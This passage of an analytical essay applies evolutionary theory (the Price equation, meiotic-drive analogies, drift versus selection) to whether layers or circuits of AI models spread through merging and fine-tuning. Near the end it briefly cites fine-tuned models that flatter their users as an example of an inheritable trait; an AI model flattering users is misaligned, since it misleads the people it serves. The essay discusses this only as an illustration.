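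p′ = p + (2k − 1) p(1 − p)

With fair merging, k is 0.5 and the share changes only by chance. These numbers are illustrative and don't come from any real population of models.

The Price equation gives the same total change for this example whether we count layers or models, but it divides that total differently. If we count layers, an A layer leaves 1.2 copies on average in the first generation and a B layer leaves 0.8, so the whole rise of ten percentage points is due to selection. If we count models, each takes part in the same number of merges, so all have equal fitness and the selection term is zero. The ten points are then due to transmission. A theory of whole models can therefore describe the spread of A correctly, but only if it includes biased transmission as well as differences in the models' success.

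Version A could spread even if it made the models that carry it worse. While A is rare, almost every model with A is merged with one that carries B, so the number of copies of A grows by a factor of about 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 per generation. If developers discarded a fifth of the merged models with A and none of those with B, the factor would be 1.4 × 0.8 = 1.12, and A would still become more common. They would have to discard more than about 29 per cent of the models with A to stop it from spreading. The t haplotype spreads in the same way, even though it harms the mice that carry it.

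### What could bias a real merge?

Layer A has a lasting advantage over layer B only if some property of A makes merging methods keep it and A's descendants inherit that property. Suppose a developer always takes one layer from whichever model comes first in a configuration file. This favours a position in the list, and over many merges the models carrying A and B would come first about equally often, so neither layer would gain a lasting advantage.

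A layer could plausibly spread because its changes are large, whether or not it works better. When two models' changes conflict, the merging method TIES favours the larger ones, so a version that training had moved further from the base model would win more often. In Choudhary and colleagues' merge of two safety models, the refusal model's larger changes won 73.5 per cent of conflicts, but the merged model could no longer classify prompts.

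That is close to the 0.7 in the example, but it counts single weights in one merge, not whole layers. It also doesn't show that the merged layer's changes would be large enough to win the next merge, and a developer could rescale the two sets of changes beforehand. A driving part would have to keep its advantage through several rounds of merging and fine-tuning. The experiment shows only that a merge can favour one parent's weights for reasons other than quality.

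Estimates of importance could introduce another bias. Some methods give a part more copies, or a larger share of a merge, if it seems to contribute more to the model's performance. This spreads useful parts when the estimates are accurate, but it also spreads parts whose importance is overestimated. The error could continue for generations if the descendants of those parts inherited the property that caused it.

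Because merges are rare, any such bias would act slowly. Suppose that only 5 per cent of new models come from merging and the rest are copies of randomly chosen single parents. A's share would then rise a twentieth as fast as in the example, from 50 to 50.5 per cent in the first generation, and would take about 20 generations to reach 60 per cent instead of one.

### Do engineers' choices count as selection?

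Viruses depend on outside machinery to copy them and still evolve, as Turtel points out, so parts of a model could also evolve even though engineers decide what to copy. The unit of selection depends on what the engineers compare. If they compare whole models, they select whole models, and the parts are copied along with them.

Foresight is a more serious problem. Engineers who noticed that a merging method favoured bad layers could replace the method, whereas mice can't change how meiosis works. Dalla Riva accepts that engineers direct variation, and thinks this merely speeds up evolution, provided it doesn't change what counts as success. At least on paper, correcting a biased merge would change what counts as success for a layer, because the property that had produced extra copies of it would no longer do so.

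People can correct only what they notice. Nearly all purebred Dalmatians have two copies of a mutation that raises the level of uric acid in their urine and can cause bladder stones. The mutation probably spread as breeders selected for the spotted coat. Developers' separate decisions can also add up to a trend that none of them planned. Laufer and colleagues found that about 15 per cent of derived models on Hugging Face had a different licence from their parent. About 84 per cent of these changes fitted a single ordering, broadly from restrictive licences to permissive ones, and some appeared to break the parent's terms. A licence belongs to a whole model, so this is not evidence about parts.

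### Small populations and few generations

Selection has to be strong enough to stand out from chance. In a population of N models, chance typically moves a share p by about √(p(1 − p)/N) in one generation. With 100 models split evenly between two versions of a layer, that is five percentage points. If one version has an advantage s, meaning that it leaves a fraction s more copies, selection moves its share by about s × p(1 − p). An advantage of 1 per cent therefore adds only a quarter of a point. Selection can still prevail over many generations, because it always pushes the same way while chance pushes both ways. *Fruit of Preterition* gives the usual rule of thumb, that selection can detect an advantage only if

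|s|N ≥ 1

so a population of 100 needs an advantage of at least 1 per cent.

Hugging Face had 1.86 million models when Laufer and colleagues studied it, but the population size, N, should include only models that could use the same layer. For Granite 3.1 and its derivatives, N would be at most 147, so a layer would need an advantage of about 0.7 per cent for selection to outweigh chance. Even 147 is too high, because only two of the base model's 18 direct children had derivatives of their own, and all later generations descended from those two. When so few models reproduce, a mediocre layer could easily become common because it happened to be in one of them.

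A biased merge can overcome this problem if the bias is strong. In the formula for merging, 2k − 1 replaces s. When k is 0.7, this equals 0.4, which satisfies the rule in a population of only three models. If merges make up 5 per cent of new models, the value falls to 0.02, and the population needs at least 50 models. A strong bias can therefore spread a part in a population too small for weak selection on parts to work.

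The shortage of generations is harder to overcome, since the rule of thumb assumes that selection has plenty of time. Over t generations, the effect of selection grows in proportion to t but the typical effect of chance only in proportion to √t. For two equally common versions, selection exceeds chance when

s > 2/√(tN)

This rough estimate treats p as constant. With 100 models, it gives a minimum advantage of 2 per cent over 100 generations, which is close to the rule of thumb. Over two generations, the minimum is 14 per cent.

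Real model family trees are much closer to two generations deep than to 100. Laufer and colleagues counted about 191,000 links from a model to a fine-tuned version of it. Only about 41,000 of the fine-tuned models had a recorded grandparent, and about 11,000 had a great-grandparent. So most branches end after one round of fine-tuning, before the effects of selection on inherited differences could accumulate.

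Automated searches can produce generations of models much faster than a community of developers. Sakana AI's evolutionary merging and Feng and colleagues' breeding of fragments both ran for 100 generations or more. Selection on parts would be most likely in searches like these, particularly if they merged many models and carried their populations over from one project to the next. If a search ends with the release of one model, the other versions of each part have no further descendants, and the released version again spreads with its host model.

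### Parts without fixed boundaries

All these calculations assume that we can count copies of a part. *Fruit of Preterition* concedes that persistent lineages would be hard to identify for the branches of a cell's chemical network, and circuits pose the same problem, especially when fine-tuning rewires them. We can't calculate w without knowing which later circuit came from which earlier one.

The t haplotype suggests a partial answer. It contains many genes but behaves as one unit because stretches of it lie in reverse order on the chromosome, which largely prevents recombination with the normal version. Its boundaries depend on how chromosomes recombine, not on what its genes do. Similarly, the merging method determines which parts of a model can spread as units through merging. If developers always exchange blocks of four layers, each block is a unit, and a circuit within one block can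 spread with it. A circuit that spans two blocks will break up whenever the blocks come from different parents, unless both parents have compatible versions of it.

This makes the block the unit of selection, even when a circuit inside it is the reason for its success. The rest of the block is copied along with that circuit, just as all of a model's layers are copied together when developers copy a checkpoint. Smaller blocks would allow finer selection but would break up more circuits.

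Turtel's other candidates, traits, avoid the problem of boundaries because we can count how many models show a behaviour without locating it in the weights. But we would then need another way to tell whether models inherited the behaviour or acquired it independently. If two fine-tuned models both flatter their users, one may have learned this behaviour from the other's text, both may have inherited it from their base model, or their developers may have trained them on similar ratings. These cases would differ in the Price equation because only a trait that came from an earlier model adds to that model's count of descendants.
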